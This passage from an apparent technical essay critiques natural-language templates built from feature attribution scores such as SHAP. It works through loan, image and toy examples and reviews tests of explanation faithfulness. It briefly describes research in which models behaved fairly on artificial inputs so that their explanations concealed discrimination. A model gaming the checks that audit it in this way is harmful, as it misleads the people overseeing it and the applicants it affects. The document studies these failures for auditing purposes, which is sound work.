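The text also calls the complex structure large, the rectangular one medium and the circular one small. These words refer to area. The largest complex shape covers 22% of the image, the largest rectangle 8% and the largest circle 2%. Because the areas happen to follow the same order as the scores, readers could easily take "large" to mean influential. If the circle had scored 0.42, it would have moved to the front of the list, but the text would still have called it small.

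Combining the shapes in a category can even reverse the sign of a shape's reported influence. The program takes the score from the whole category but the size from its largest member. Suppose an image has many small complex shapes with a total score of +0.50 and one large complex shape with a score of −0.08. The category's total is +0.42, so the program would write that "a large complex structure" supported the prediction, even though the only large complex shape in the image counted against it.

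The generated text leaves out shapes that oppose the prediction. The main part of Prabhakaran and colleagues' paper presents a template with a clause for negative evidence, but the procedure in the appendix keeps only positive categories. If other categories in the example had a combined score of −0.60, they would cancel most of the 0.69 in favour, but the sentence would be the same as if they had scored zero.

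When no category has a positive total, the program prints that the prediction is "primarily supported by the background context". No score supports this claim, because MorphoSHAP never measures what the background contributes. It scores the shapes by replacing different combinations of them with grey and recording how the model's output changes, but it always leaves the background in place.

If no category has a positive total, the shapes together did not raise the model's output for the predicted class. Crediting the background, as the default sentence does, then seems natural, but the output for the background alone might be no higher than for a plain grey image. Comparing those two outputs would be one way to check. Without that comparison, the program could truthfully report that no type of shape supported the prediction overall. Pourghasem's template for non-experts has a similar flaw,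 since it is worded as if scores near zero proved that no feature mattered.

### How much of the attribution the text mentions

Feldhus and colleagues propose a measure of how much a text leaves out, which they call *coverage*:

$$\text{Coverage}(S_V) = \frac{\sum_i |v_i|}{\lVert S \rVert}$$

The $v_i$ are the scores of the features that the text $S_V$ mentions, and $\lVert S \rVert$ is the total of all the scores, ignoring signs. A text that mentions every feature has a coverage of 1.

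In the loan case, where the total is 1.033, a text that named only the current account, assets and savings would have a coverage of

$$\frac{0.409 + 0.164 + 0.152}{1.033} = 0.70$$

By the same measure, the default text about the *Titanic* crewman covers at most 58%, because it names only gender. If it also named country and age, it would cover at most 95%. The exact figures depend on how much the remaining contributions cancel out, and iBreakDown prints only their net sum.

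The three features in the loan text cover 70% of the influence overall, but they cover 87% of the influence towards refusal and none of the influence towards credit. Calculating coverage separately for each side would show this difference.

In their experiments, Feldhus and colleagues count only the positive scores, because their texts explain only the outcome that the model predicted. This version of the measure can't detect missing counterevidence. If the three categories in the MorphoSHAP example were the only positive ones, the text would have a positive-only coverage of 100% despite omitting −0.60 of negative influence, while its ordinary coverage would be 53%.

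Neither version takes account of the wording. A text that called the applicant's debit "trivial" would have the same coverage as one that called it the main reason for refusal. Coverage can help designers find texts that omit too much, but they have to check separately that the words fit the scores.

### When leaving something out misleads

Designers have good reason to leave some scores out, since readers can't use them all. Feldhus and colleagues used texts of up to 80 tokens (words or parts of words), each with its own score. They argue that putting every relation between tokens and scores into words would overwhelm people. Their participants didn't show much interest in more figures either. Eight of them rated whether numeric scores would be useful in the template texts, and the average was 2.63 on a scale from 1 to 5. Izdebski recommends naming three pieces of evidence and mentioning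 that the others matter less.

This justifies short texts, but not most of the problems above. The sentence about "all other variables" in iBreakDown would be just as short with the right number. MorphoSHAP could describe a prediction as "mainly supported by a complex structure, with some support from a rectangular one", which is no harder to read than the current wording.

A text can safely omit many small scores if what it states about the rest is true. For the refused applicant, one more sentence would be enough: "Housing and three smaller factors counted in your favour, with 19% of the total influence." The reader would not learn that the loan's purpose scored 0.008, but would know that some factors counted in the applicant's favour and roughly how much.

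One net figure for all the omitted features is less informative than separate totals for positive and negative influences. In iBreakDown, omitted contributions of +0.05 and −0.05 would add up to zero, whereas SAP's totals would show both.

A text can also mislead if its list of features ends between two with almost equal scores. If the loan text named only two features, it would include assets (0.164) and omit savings (0.152), and the applicant might conclude that savings hardly mattered. A program could avoid this by ending the list only where there is a clear gap between one score and the next, though this might make some texts slightly longer.

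Sometimes, though, a small score is the most informative one. Izdebski argues that readers can use an explanation to spot a bad model, because evidence that makes no sense suggests that the model may not be trustworthy. They can do this only if the text includes that evidence. In the loan case, the odd credit for delayed payments ranks sixth out of nine, so a text limited to the top three would omit the clearest sign that something may be wrong with the model or the scores. An applicant may not need that detail, but anyone checking the lender's model should have the full table as well as the text.

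## Does a strong word mean that the model is sensitive to the feature?

A strong word does not reliably mean that the model is sensitive to the feature. Even with a full table of correct scores, a reader may be unable to tell what would happen if one of the features changed. Even in models small enough to work out by hand, the prediction can change sharply when a feature that scores zero changes, and it can stay the same when the highest-scoring feature changes.

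### "Trivially affected" by a feature that matters

Suppose a lender's model calculates a risk rating from the number of late payments an applicant made last year, $a$, and the length of the loan in months, $b$:

$$f(a, b) = 0.10\,a + 0.01\,b$$

The average applicant made 3 late payments and wants a 20-month loan, which gives a rating of 0.5. Another applicant also made 3 late payments but wants a 60-month loan, and so has a rating of 0.9.

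For a linear model with independent features, a SHAP score is just the feature's coefficient times its distance from the average, as Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues show in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020):

$$\phi_i = \beta_i\,\bigl(x_i - \mathbb{E}[X_i]\bigr)$$

Late payments score 0.10 × (3 − 3) = 0, and loan length scores 0.01 × (60 − 20) = 0.4, which is the whole difference from the average rating. A program could print, "The risk rating was primarily influenced by the length of the loan and trivially affected by late payments." Another late payment would raise the rating by 0.10, as much as adding ten months to the loan, but the applicant might conclude from this explanation that it would do no harm.

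A claim that the model is more sensitive to late payments than to loan length has to state the size of the change in each, because one late payment and one month are not comparable amounts. If the lender recorded loan length in years, one unit would add 0.12 and loan length would come first. A common remedy is to change each feature by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies. If the standard deviations are 0.8 late payments and 12 months, the effects are 0.08 and 0.12, and loan length comes first. If late payments had a standard deviation of 2, their effect would be 0.20 and they would come first.

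A formula in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (Li, 2026) shows how much the unit can matter. It starts from a credit score of 850, adds 2.5 points for each unit of credit history, and subtracts 15 for each credit inquiry, 4 for each delinquency and 100 for using all of the available credit instead of none. Credit use has by far the largest coefficient and history the smallest, but the average sizes of the SHAP scores are 37.5 for inquiries, 31.25 for history, 25 for credit use and 24 for delinquencies. If credit use were measured in per cent, its coefficient would drop from 100 to 1, the smallest of the four, while its SHAP scores would stay the same.

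The sign of a score can mislead too. Kumar and colleagues use the model $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$, where $x$ has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The average prediction is 0, and at $x = 1$ the prediction is 2, the highest possible, so $x$ scores +2. Someone who reads that $x$ strongly raised the prediction might raise $x$ further, but at $x = 2$ the prediction falls to 1.

### A "strong" feature that changes nothing

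Now suppose a model flags an application if the applicant is unemployed or has an overdrawn account. The output is 1 for a flag and 0 for no flag. One applicant has both problems, and the baseline is an applicant with neither. Whichever problem we learn about first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Averaged over the two orders, each feature scores 0.5, so a program would describe them as equally strong influences. Yet the flag stays if the applicant only pays off the overdraft or only finds a job.

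If the model flags only applicants with both problems, the scores are again 0.5 each, because the output now rises when we learn about the second problem. The text would be the same, but solving either problem alone would remove the flag.

Changing the baseline does not fully solve this. If half of all applicants are unemployed and, independently, half are overdrawn, each feature scores 0.125 in the "either" model and 0.375 in the "both" model when measured against the average prediction. Labels that only compare the features with each other would still be the same in the two models, because the features have equal scores within each model.

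Kumar and colleagues argue that people don't explain events by dividing up the credit in this way. They borrow an example about a species of beetle that grows long wings at certain temperatures if it has either of two mutations. For a beetle with both mutations, people prefer to cite the temperature, because the wings would not have grown without it. Shapley's rule also gives the temperature the most credit. If the baseline is a beetle with neither mutation at the wrong temperature, the temperature scores ⅔ and each mutation ⅙. But the mutations still get some credit, although removing either one alone would make no difference.

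When features interact, they can also get equal scores even if the model is much more sensitive to one than to another. Kumar and colleagues show that if a model multiplies independent features that each average zero, every feature gets the same score, whatever its value. For $f = x_1 x_2$ with $x_1 = 10$ and $x_2 = 0.1$, the prediction is 1 and each feature scores 0.5. Increasing $x_1$ by 1 adds 0.1 to the prediction, while increasing $x_2$ by 1 adds 10.

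### Features that move together

When features are correlated, a feature that the model ignores can receive a high score. Suppose a model uses only income, but everyone in the data with the same postcode has the same income. If SHAP averages only over people who share the known values, the postcode reveals the income. A total of 0.4 would then be split into 0.2 for each feature, and a text would present postcode as a strong influence even though changing it alone would not change the prediction.

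If SHAP instead fills in unknown values from other people, income scores 0.4 and postcode scores 0. Kumar and colleagues describe a dispute over which result is better. Some researchers want postcode to receive a score because the score can reveal that a model relies on a stand-in for something else. Others find it paradoxical to credit a feature the model doesn't use. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two versions can differ by any factor when features are perfectly correlated, so "the Shapley value" of a feature has no definite meaning until the researcher says which version they mean.

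Kumar and colleagues also cite work by Slack and others, who hid discrimination by exploiting the unrealistic applicants that the second version creates. Their models discriminated in realistic cases but behaved differently on the artificial ones, which made the explanations look fair. A template would describe the feature behind the discrimination as weak, because its score was low.

Duplicating a feature can change which feature ranks first. Suppose income scores 0.30 and savings 0.20, and the two are independent. If the lender adds annual income to a table that already contains monthly income, and SHAP averages only over people with matching values, each version of income gets 0.15. Savings then becomes the "primary" influence, even though no applicant's prediction has changed. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, found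 that SHAP explanations depend on how designers encode a feature.

### No general rule for reading sensitivity from the scores

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for a wide range of models, the scores do not contain the information a reader would need to spot such cases. Their theorem covers every attribution method with two properties. One is local accuracy, which makes the scores add up to the distance from the baseline. The other is that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score that its own function would give it. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slope along a straight line from a baseline to the case.

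Imagine someone who sees only the scores and has to decide whether the model reacts to small changes in a feature. The hit rate is how often this person correctly detects a reaction, and the false-alarm rate is how often they report one that isn't there. Whatever rule they use, in the worst case

$$\text{hit rate} \le \text{false-alarm rate}$$

Tossing a coin does equally well. The same limit applies to deciding whether an increase in the feature would raise or lower the prediction.

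The proof uses the fact that scores depend on the model's behaviour far from the case being explained. If a model has one feature and predicts 0.7 for an applicant, the feature's score is 0.7 minus the average prediction. The score is zero if the average is 0.7, even if the model is steep near the applicant, and 0.4 if the average is 0.3, even if the model is flat there. Bilodeau and colleagues can therefore combine any behaviour near the applicant with any score by adjusting the predictions for other people.

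This assumes that the feature varies continuously and that part of the baseline lies outside the range of changes in question. It also assumes that the possible models are flexible enough to behave one way near the case and another way elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size are flexible enough, but linear models are not. With a linear model, anyone who knows the score, the applicant's value and the average can work out the coefficient, unless the value equals the average, as it does for the late payments.

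The theorem is about the worst case, and in practice training might favour models whose scores do track sensitivity. Bilodeau and colleagues found little sign of this in neural networks trained on eight datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test, although LIME and simple slopes sometimes did much better. Their paper also quotes a study of clinical trials that treated near-zero Shapley values as evidence that some rules for admitting patients had no effect on the measured result. The rules may have had no effect, but the scores alone couldn't establish that.

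Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask whether an explanation reveals anything about the model's other predictions. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions that would still be possible if the reader knew only the prediction being explained. SHAP explanations are not informative for decision trees of unlimited depth, because a deep enough tree can match any finite set of other predictions and still produce the same scores for the present case. The scores become informative if the reader knows that the tree has at most a certain depth.

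That is a weak requirement, since an informative explanation may rule out very little. But the result suggests a practical improvement, which is to add facts about the model's simplicity or stability to the explanation, as Günther and colleagues propose. For example, a template could state how much the prediction changes when the applicant's income changes by up to 10%.

### High scores for features that cannot matter

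The late payments and the overdraft each show one kind of mismatch, and researchers who use formal logic to study explanations have found models with both. They call a feature *relevant* if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction. An irrelevant feature can take any value without affecting that guarantee.

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) gives an example with four yes-or-no features that works like an alarm. The alarm sounds only when it is switched on and exactly one of three sensors has been triggered. It is currently on but silent, because no sensor has been triggered. Triggering any one sensor would make it sound, while switching it off would change nothing. If all 16 combinations of feature values are equally likely, the switch scores +0.17 and each sensor −0.12. A program that ranks features by the size of their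 scores would therefore name the switch as the primary influence.

The switch gets this score because an alarm that is on sounds more often than average. A template that lists opposing features separately would at least present it as something that counted against silence. That doesn't help with an example in Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*:

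| | $x_2 = 0$ | $x_2 = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1 = 0$ | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| $x_1 = 1$ | 1 | 1 |

For the case (1, 1), the prediction is 1. Changing $x_2$ to 0 would leave it at 1, but changing $x_1$ to 0 would raise it to 1.5. If all four combinations are equally likely, the average prediction is 0.75. Learning $x_1$ first raises the expected prediction from 0.75 to 1, and learning it after $x_2$ lowers the expected prediction from 1.25 to 1. These two changes cancel, so $x_1$ scores 0 and $x_2$ gets the entire 0.25 difference between the prediction and the average. A text based on these scores would call $x_1$ trivial and credit the prediction to $x_2$, even though $x_2$ has no effect while $x_1$ is 1.

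*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no models with any number of features. Létoffé and colleagues constructed smooth models with the same fault, so it is not limited to yes-or-no features.

Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 models that have four yes-or-no features and whose output varies. In 62% of them, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in at least one of the model's 16 cases. Across all cases, this happened in only 10%, and an irrelevant feature had the largest score in only 0.16%. These figures give equal weight to every possible model and every input. Trained models and real applicants are not evenly distributed, so the rates in practice could be higher or lower.

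*The Explanation Game* (2025) traces the fault to the use of expected predictions. It instead assigns 1 to a set of features if fixing their values guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise. Shapley's rule then divides the 1 among the features. In the table above, $x_1$ now scores 1 and $x_2$ scores 0. In the alarm example, each sensor scores ⅓ and the switch scores 0.

These corrected scores are better at identifying irrelevant features, but they don't measure sensitivity either. For the applicant who is both unemployed and overdrawn, each problem still scores 0.5, since either one guarantees the flag. In the risk-rating model, late payments and loan length would score 0.5 each if even tiny changes in the rating counted. Late payments would no longer look trivial, but the scores wouldn't show the tenfold difference in effect per unit. The scores are also never negative, so a template couldn't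 use them to report that a feature counted against the outcome.

These scores can also be hard to compute. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) includes a proof that calculating them exactly is NP-hard for some types of classifier, so no fast general method is known. Létoffé and colleagues describe a program, nuSHAP, that estimates the scores by sampling. For complex models, it checks the guarantee only against a sample of cases, so it could miss an exception outside the sample.

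Létoffé and colleagues conclude that there is "essentially no correlation" between the rankings from nuSHAP and SHAP, but their figures are more mixed. The average overlap between the rankings, measured on a scale from 0 to 1 that emphasizes the top few features, was 0.84 for a small dataset of iris flowers and 0 for images of handwritten digits.

### When methods disagree

Different methods can rank the same features in different orders and all be correct. For the applicant with 3 late payments and a 60-month loan, four calculations give the following scores:

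| Calculation | Late payments | Loan length |
|---|---|---|
| Slope (gradient) | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Slope times the applicant's value | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| SHAP, compared with the average applicant | 0 | 0.40 |
| SHAP, compared with approved applicants | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The last row shows the case where approved applicants average 1 late payment and a loan length of 50 months. Late payments are the "primary" influence in the first and last rows, and loan length is in the other two.

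In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four datasets, including the German credit data that Forrest and colleagues used. They measured whether the methods picked the same top features and gave them the same order and direction. The methods often disagreed, and they disagreed more on the credit data than on criminal records, which had fewer features. On news text, most pairs of methods gave fewer than one in ten of the top words the same rank and direction. LIME and SHAP agreed closely on images when they scored whole regions.

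Much of the disagreement between methods on tabular data seems to arise because they measure different things. Plain slopes agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages slopes over slightly altered copies of a case, and slope times value agreed with Integrated Gradients. But the two slope-only methods consistently disagreed with the two that also use the feature's value. This looks like the division between sensitivity and contribution. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) supports this reading with a standard toy model of chaotic weather, where SHAP and Integrated Gradients gave similar results when both used the average state as their baseline.

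The baseline can't explain every disagreement, however. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) tests a classifier on the film review "plot is fun but confusing". Two common ways of replacing missing words both rank "confusing" and "fun" highest, but they often misplace "plot" and "but" relative to the paper's reference ranking. The results also vary with the number of samples. A template that names three words might therefore include the wrong third word.

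Several models can also fit the same data well. Li trained five models on data from the credit-score formula, and all five predicted well. SHAP ranked inquiries first and history second for every model, but the order of credit use and delinquencies was reversed for two of them. Li takes this as evidence that no single explanation is valid, but each set of scores may correctly describe its own model. The results only show that a text can be faithful to the model without revealing the formula that generated the data.

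Practitioners have no agreed way to choose between methods. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often encountered disagreements between explanations. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another. In a separate survey, 12 of the 14 people who reported such disagreements at work relied on personal rules of thumb or had no way to resolve them. A reader of a template text usually sees the result of only one method, with no sign that another would have produced a different "primary" influence.

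### Saying what the comparison is

A defender of SHAP can accept all these examples and reply that the scores were never meant to measure sensitivity. Kumar and colleagues describe SHAP scores as answers to the question "Why this prediction rather than the average one?" By that standard, the late payments should score zero, because the applicant had exactly the average number.

Sarpong and Commey make a similar defence of baselines. They report that Integrated Gradients can give most features opposite signs depending on whether the baseline is zero or the average. They consider this a fault only if researchers leave the baseline unstated or present their scores as the only correct ones. By this standard, the refused applicant's text is at fault, while iBreakDown's at least mentions the average.

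This defence is sound for the scores but not for a phrase like "trivially affected by late payments", which leaves out the comparison. Adding "compared with the average applicant" makes the phrase true, but the average may still be a poor comparison. Kumar and colleagues note that there may be no one with the average prediction, as when a model outputs only 0 or 1. Someone who has been refused might learn more from a comparison with approved applicants. Lenders also have to choose which group to compare an applicant with when the law requires them to give reasons.

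The misleading sentence about the risk rating could become:

> Your risk rating is 0.9, compared with 0.5 for the average applicant. The whole difference comes from the length of your loan, which is 60 months rather than the average 20. Your three late payments are average, so they do not add to the difference, but one more would raise your rating by 0.1.

The program can write everything except the final clause from the scores and averages. To write the final clause, it has to run the model again with four late payments. The clause describes only the model's response to that one change. In real life, a late payment might also affect other features, such as the applicant's savings.

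For the flagged application, the text could be: "The model flagged your application because you are unemployed and your account is overdrawn. Either would have been enough, so fixing only one will not remove the flag." A program can check this by running the model once with each problem removed. The number of runs grows quickly with more features and possible values. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 runs are enough to detect, with over 90% reliability, whether 5% changes in ten features can move a prediction by more than 1%. This estimate assumes a limit on how steep the model can be.

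## How can the wording be tested against the model?

Anyone who can run the model can test a phrase like "primarily influenced by income" by changing the input and checking what happens to the prediction. Researchers have mostly run such tests on attribution scores or on text written by language models, so the tests need some adapting for a template's words. Other tests instead have a person or another model read the text and try to predict the output.

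### Removing the features that a text names

*Comprehensiveness* is how far the prediction falls when we remove the features that an explanation names. *Sufficiency* is how far it falls when we keep only those features and remove everything else:

$$\text{Comp} = f(x) - f(x_{\text{without named}}), \qquad \text{Suff} = f(x) - f(x_{\text{only named}})$$

Here $f$ is the model's output for the outcome it originally predicted. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. "Removing" a feature means replacing its value with an uninformative one, such as the feature's average.

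The two measures can distinguish between models with identical attribution scores. Suppose the text for the flagged applicant, who is unemployed and overdrawn, names only the overdraft. If either problem is enough for a flag, the applicant is still flagged when the overdraft is removed and when only the overdraft is kept, so both measures are 0. If the model flags only applicants with both problems, the applicant is not flagged in either case, so both measures are 1. Each feature had an attribution score of 0.5 in both models.

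*Deletion* and *insertion* test a whole ranking. For deletion, we remove features one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, and plot the prediction after each step. A good ranking makes the prediction fall early, so the area under the curve is small. For insertion, we start with every feature replaced and restore the highest-ranked first. A good ranking then gives a large area.

We use the risk-rating model from the previous section as an example. It adds 0.10 for each late payment and 0.01 for each month of the loan. The applicant has 3 late payments and a 60-month loan, and we replace removed values with the averages, 3 late payments and 20 months. To calculate the areas, we treat the two steps as a scale from 0 to 1 and join the points with straight lines.

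| Test | Order | Start | After one step | After two steps | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | loan length first | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| Deletion | late payments first | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| Insertion | loan length first | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.80 |
| Insertion | late payments first | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.60 |

Putting loan length first scores best on both tests. A text that called late payments trivial would also pass, even though the model is sensitive to them. The test replaces three late payments with the average, which is also three, so the prediction doesn't change. The test therefore misses this sensitivity, as the SHAP scores do.

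The choice of replacement value can determine which ranking the test supports. For an applicant with 3 late payments and a 25-month loan, replacing the number of late payments with zero lowers the rating by 0.30, and replacing the loan length with zero lowers it by 0.25, so late payments should come first. If the replacements are averages instead, the rating doesn't change for late payments and falls by 0.05 for loan length, so loan length should come first.

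Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, proved a general version of this for linear models. If the tester replaces features with zero, methods that take the feature's value into account, such as slope times value and Integrated Gradients, get the best deletion scores. If the tester adds random noise instead, plain slopes and SmoothGrad score best. The choice of replacement therefore partly determines whether the test rewards contribution or sensitivity. On a standard image classifier, the deletion ranking of more than 15 attribution methods also depended heavily on the replacement.

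A test favors methods that compute their scores with the same kind of removal it uses. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that a method that scores features by zeroing them should, in theory, be unbeatable when the test also measures how the predicted probability responds to zeroing. Checking whether the scores add up to the prediction's distance from the baseline is even less informative for SHAP, because methods with that property pass trivially, as Sarpong and Commey note.

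For MorphoSHAP, the image method with template sentences, Prabhakaran and colleagues report an average insertion area of 0.876 and a deletion area of 0.126 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, beating every other method they tried on both measures. But their test removes shapes by greying them out, exactly as their scoring does. It also tests the ranking of individual shapes, whereas the sentence names categories of shapes and leaves out opposing evidence. They could test the sentence by greying out only the shapes in the categories it names and comparing the result with greying out a similar area elsewhere.

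Some developers now design methods to do well on these curves, as in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026). It evaluates its method with two kinds of replacement because the results depend on which is used. A comparison with a random order gives a minimum standard, and *TabSHAP* (2026) includes one for income and heart-disease data. Even SHAP, a well-known method, fell short of this standard in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025), where its average insertion score was worse than random. That test masked features with random numbers, so the result may reflect the masking as much as SHAP's feature scores.

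### Inputs unlike the training data

A loan application with an income of zero and a term of zero months is unlike any in a credit model's training data. Earlier critics objected that when the prediction drops for such an input, we can't tell whether the cause is the lost information or the unusual input.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that this objection does not go far enough. For any one trained model, they say, replacing the features clearly caused the prediction to change. The problem, in their view, is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, but on unfamiliar inputs the prediction depends largely on things nobody meant to explain, such as the model's random initial weights.

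One example is a language model fine-tuned to classify single words as positive or negative. To remove a word, the tester replaces it with a blank symbol that never appeared in the fine-tuning data. Every importance score then depends on the model's prediction for the blank, which that data did not shape, so two copies of the model could make the same prediction for every real word and still get different scores.

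Hase and colleagues propose *counterfactual training*, which adds a copy of each training example with the same correct answer but only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words, chosen at random. The model learns to predict from partial information, so the incomplete inputs in a later removal test are no longer unfamiliar to it. Accuracy fell by only 0.7 percentage points on average across six text datasets. They acknowledge that this may not entirely eliminate the influence of the random starting point.

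Retraining also produces a different model, and tests of one model are weak evidence about another. To benefit, a lender would therefore have to use the retrained model for real decisions. For a model already in use, the tester can at least choose plausible replacement values, such as another applicant's savings, although these can still produce odd combinations.

Picard and colleagues tested existing replacements for parts of an image and found that none removed information without also producing unusual images. A classifier often made confident predictions even when the replacement filled the whole picture. Insertion gave more stable rankings than deletion, but 80% of its score came from images far from the training data, so that stability is weak evidence that the rankings are right.

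### Does the text mention what changed the prediction?

In a *counterfactual test*, the tester changes an input and, if the prediction changes, checks whether the new explanation mentions that input.

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, ran this test on language models that explain their own answers. In one example, the model judged that a description of a man in a black suit neither supported nor contradicted the statement "A tall person in a suit." When the researchers changed "suit" to "blue suit", the model sensibly changed its answer to "contradiction". But its explanation was that a man is not a tall person, and it did not mention blue.

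The researchers used a trained editing program and random adjectives and adverbs to search for inserted words that changed the model's answer but went unmentioned in its explanation. For the worst model on each of three datasets, they found such a word in 37% to 59% of test cases. The search tries only some insertions, and an explanation that passes may still be wrong about other inputs, so these figures are not overall rates of unfaithfulness.

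An explanation that repeats the entire input will always mention whatever the tester changed, so it gets a perfect score on the simple test without showing what mattered. The loan text by Forrest and colleagues lists all nine features, so it would also pass, even if its program had assigned the scores at random.

Siegel, Camburu and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, identify this loophole and a second fault. The simple test counts only changes in the model's top answer. A rise in the probability of refusal from 49% to 51% counts because it flips the decision, but a rise from 1% to 49% doesn't, although it is 24 times as large.

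Their *Correlational Counterfactual Test* measures the full shift in the model's probabilities:

$$\text{TVD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_y |P(y) - Q(y)|$$

$P$ and $Q$ are the probabilities before and after the change, and $y$ runs over the possible answers. With only two answers, such as approve and refuse, the shift is the change in the probability of refusal. Siegel and colleagues then calculate the correlation between the size of the shift and whether the explanation mentions the change. A high score requires the text to mention changes with large effects and leave out changes with small ones.

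In an invented example, a tester changes four features of an application, one at a time, and checks whether the new text from each of three templates names the changed feature.

| Feature changed | Shift in probability | Template A | Template B | Template C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.50 | named | not named | named |
| Savings | 0.30 | named | named | named |
| Loan length | 0.10 | not named | named | named |
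| Housing | 0.10 | not named | not named | named |
| **Correlation** | | **0.90** | **−0.30** | **none** |

Template C mentions every feature, so its mentions don't vary and can't be correlated with the shifts. It would have tied for first under the simple test.

The repaired test also ranked real explanations differently. Siegel and colleagues tested Llama 2, a family of language models, on three datasets. When the largest model answered first and explained afterwards, it failed the simple test least often on a set of common-sense questions, at 24.1%, compared with 29.3% on pairs of sentences like the one about the suit. By correlation, the common-sense explanations did worse, at 0.083 compared with 0.411 for the sentence pairs. They tended to repeat much of the question, so they mentioned important and unimportant words alike.

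*Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with 62 models, found that much of the apparent difference between types of model came from the length of their explanations. Longer explanations mention more of the words that matter, but also more of those that don't. The equivalent of length for a template is the number of features it names, so a fair comparison of two templates should let both name the same number.

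That study also simplified the test by correlating mentions with whether the answer changed at all. This version accounted for 92% of the variation in the full correlational scores, while the original mention test accounted for 6%. A tester who can see a model's decisions but not its probabilities can therefore still run a useful version of the test.

Whether an explanation mentions a feature is a crude measure for templates, however, because "trivially affected by savings" and "primarily influenced by savings" both count as mentioning savings. The general formula in the 2024 paper by Siegel and colleagues allows an explanation to give each feature a degree of importance, but their experiments record only whether a feature is mentioned. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) comes closer to a graded measure by comparing a concept's effect on a model's answers with how often the model's explanations cite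 that concept as an influence.

### Would an untrained model get the same text?

If an explanation describes what a model has learned, it should change when we remove what the model learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced a test based on this idea. The test replaces a neural network's learned weights with random ones, either all at once or layer by layer, and compares the explanations before and after. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists the test as applicable to natural-language explanations.

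In *DISSOLVR*, Ramani, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested explanations of how well chemicals dissolve. Their model uses decision trees, and a language model turns its Shapley values and other evidence into an explanation. The language model might ignore this evidence and write plausible chemistry from general knowledge, so for each of 30 cases the researchers produced one explanation from the trained model and one from a randomly initialised copy, using the same instructions. Another language model rated how far the two texts agreed, from 1 to 5.

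| What the judge compared | Mean agreement |
|---|---|
| Conclusions | 1.37 |
| Reasoning | 1.53 |
| Causes | 1.90 |
| Completeness | 2.53 |
| **Mean of the four** | **1.83** |

Ramani and colleagues conclude that the text is "strictly faithful" to the model's evidence. The low agreement suggests that the language model used the numbers it received, but it doesn't show that it reported them correctly. A program that reversed every sign would also write different texts for the two models, and only a direct check of the signs and values would catch the error. Some disagreement about the conclusions was inevitable because each explanation includes the predicted solubility. Measuring the agreement between two texts about the same trained model would also help, because it would show how much the wording varies by itself.

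*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) shows that explanations can score well on randomisation checks because they contain random components that differ between runs. It also shows that randomising only a network's upper layers leaves some of its internal activity nearly unchanged, so a good explanation should stay partly the same.

Template text passes this test almost automatically because it changes whenever the order of the scores changes. Comparing the strength of the wording is more revealing. Suppose an untrained credit model gives every applicant a refusal probability between 49% and 51%. Labels based on each feature's share of the total can still name a primary influence for every applicant. If "primarily" appears as often for the untrained model as for the trained one, readers can't learn from the word how much any feature moved the prediction.

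### Testing the strength labels

The same ideas can test strength labels directly. First, generate texts for a few hundred applicants who were not in the training data, and record the label that each feature received. Next, change one feature by a fixed amount, such as one standard deviation, hold the others constant and run the model again. Repeat this for every feature of every applicant. Finally, average the size of the change for each label $\ell$:

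$$\bar{\Delta}_\ell = \frac{1}{n_\ell} \sum_{(x,i)\,\text{labelled}\,\ell} \bigl| f(x^{(i)}) - f(x) \bigr|$$

Here $x^{(i)}$ is applicant $x$ with feature $i$ changed, and $n_\ell$ is the number of times the label appeared. If the labels track sensitivity, the average should be largest for "primarily" and smallest for "trivially".

These results are invented, for 100 applicants with five features each:

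| Label | Times used | Average change in refusal probability | Changes of 5 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primarily | 100 | 8 points | 70 |
| Slightly | 200 | 3 points | 40 |
| Trivially | 200 | 1 point | 16 |

The averages are in the right order, but individual labels are less reliable. Thirty of the 100 "primary" influences moved the prediction by less than 5 points, and 16 "trivial" ones moved it by at least 5 points. An applicant reads only one text, so a tester should report these errors as well as the averages.

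The averages can also look good when the labels are useless within each feature. If income is usually labeled "primary" and age is usually labeled "trivial", the table may show only that the model is more sensitive to income than to age. The tester should therefore also check whether income moves the prediction more for applicants whose text labels it primary than for those whose text labels it trivial.

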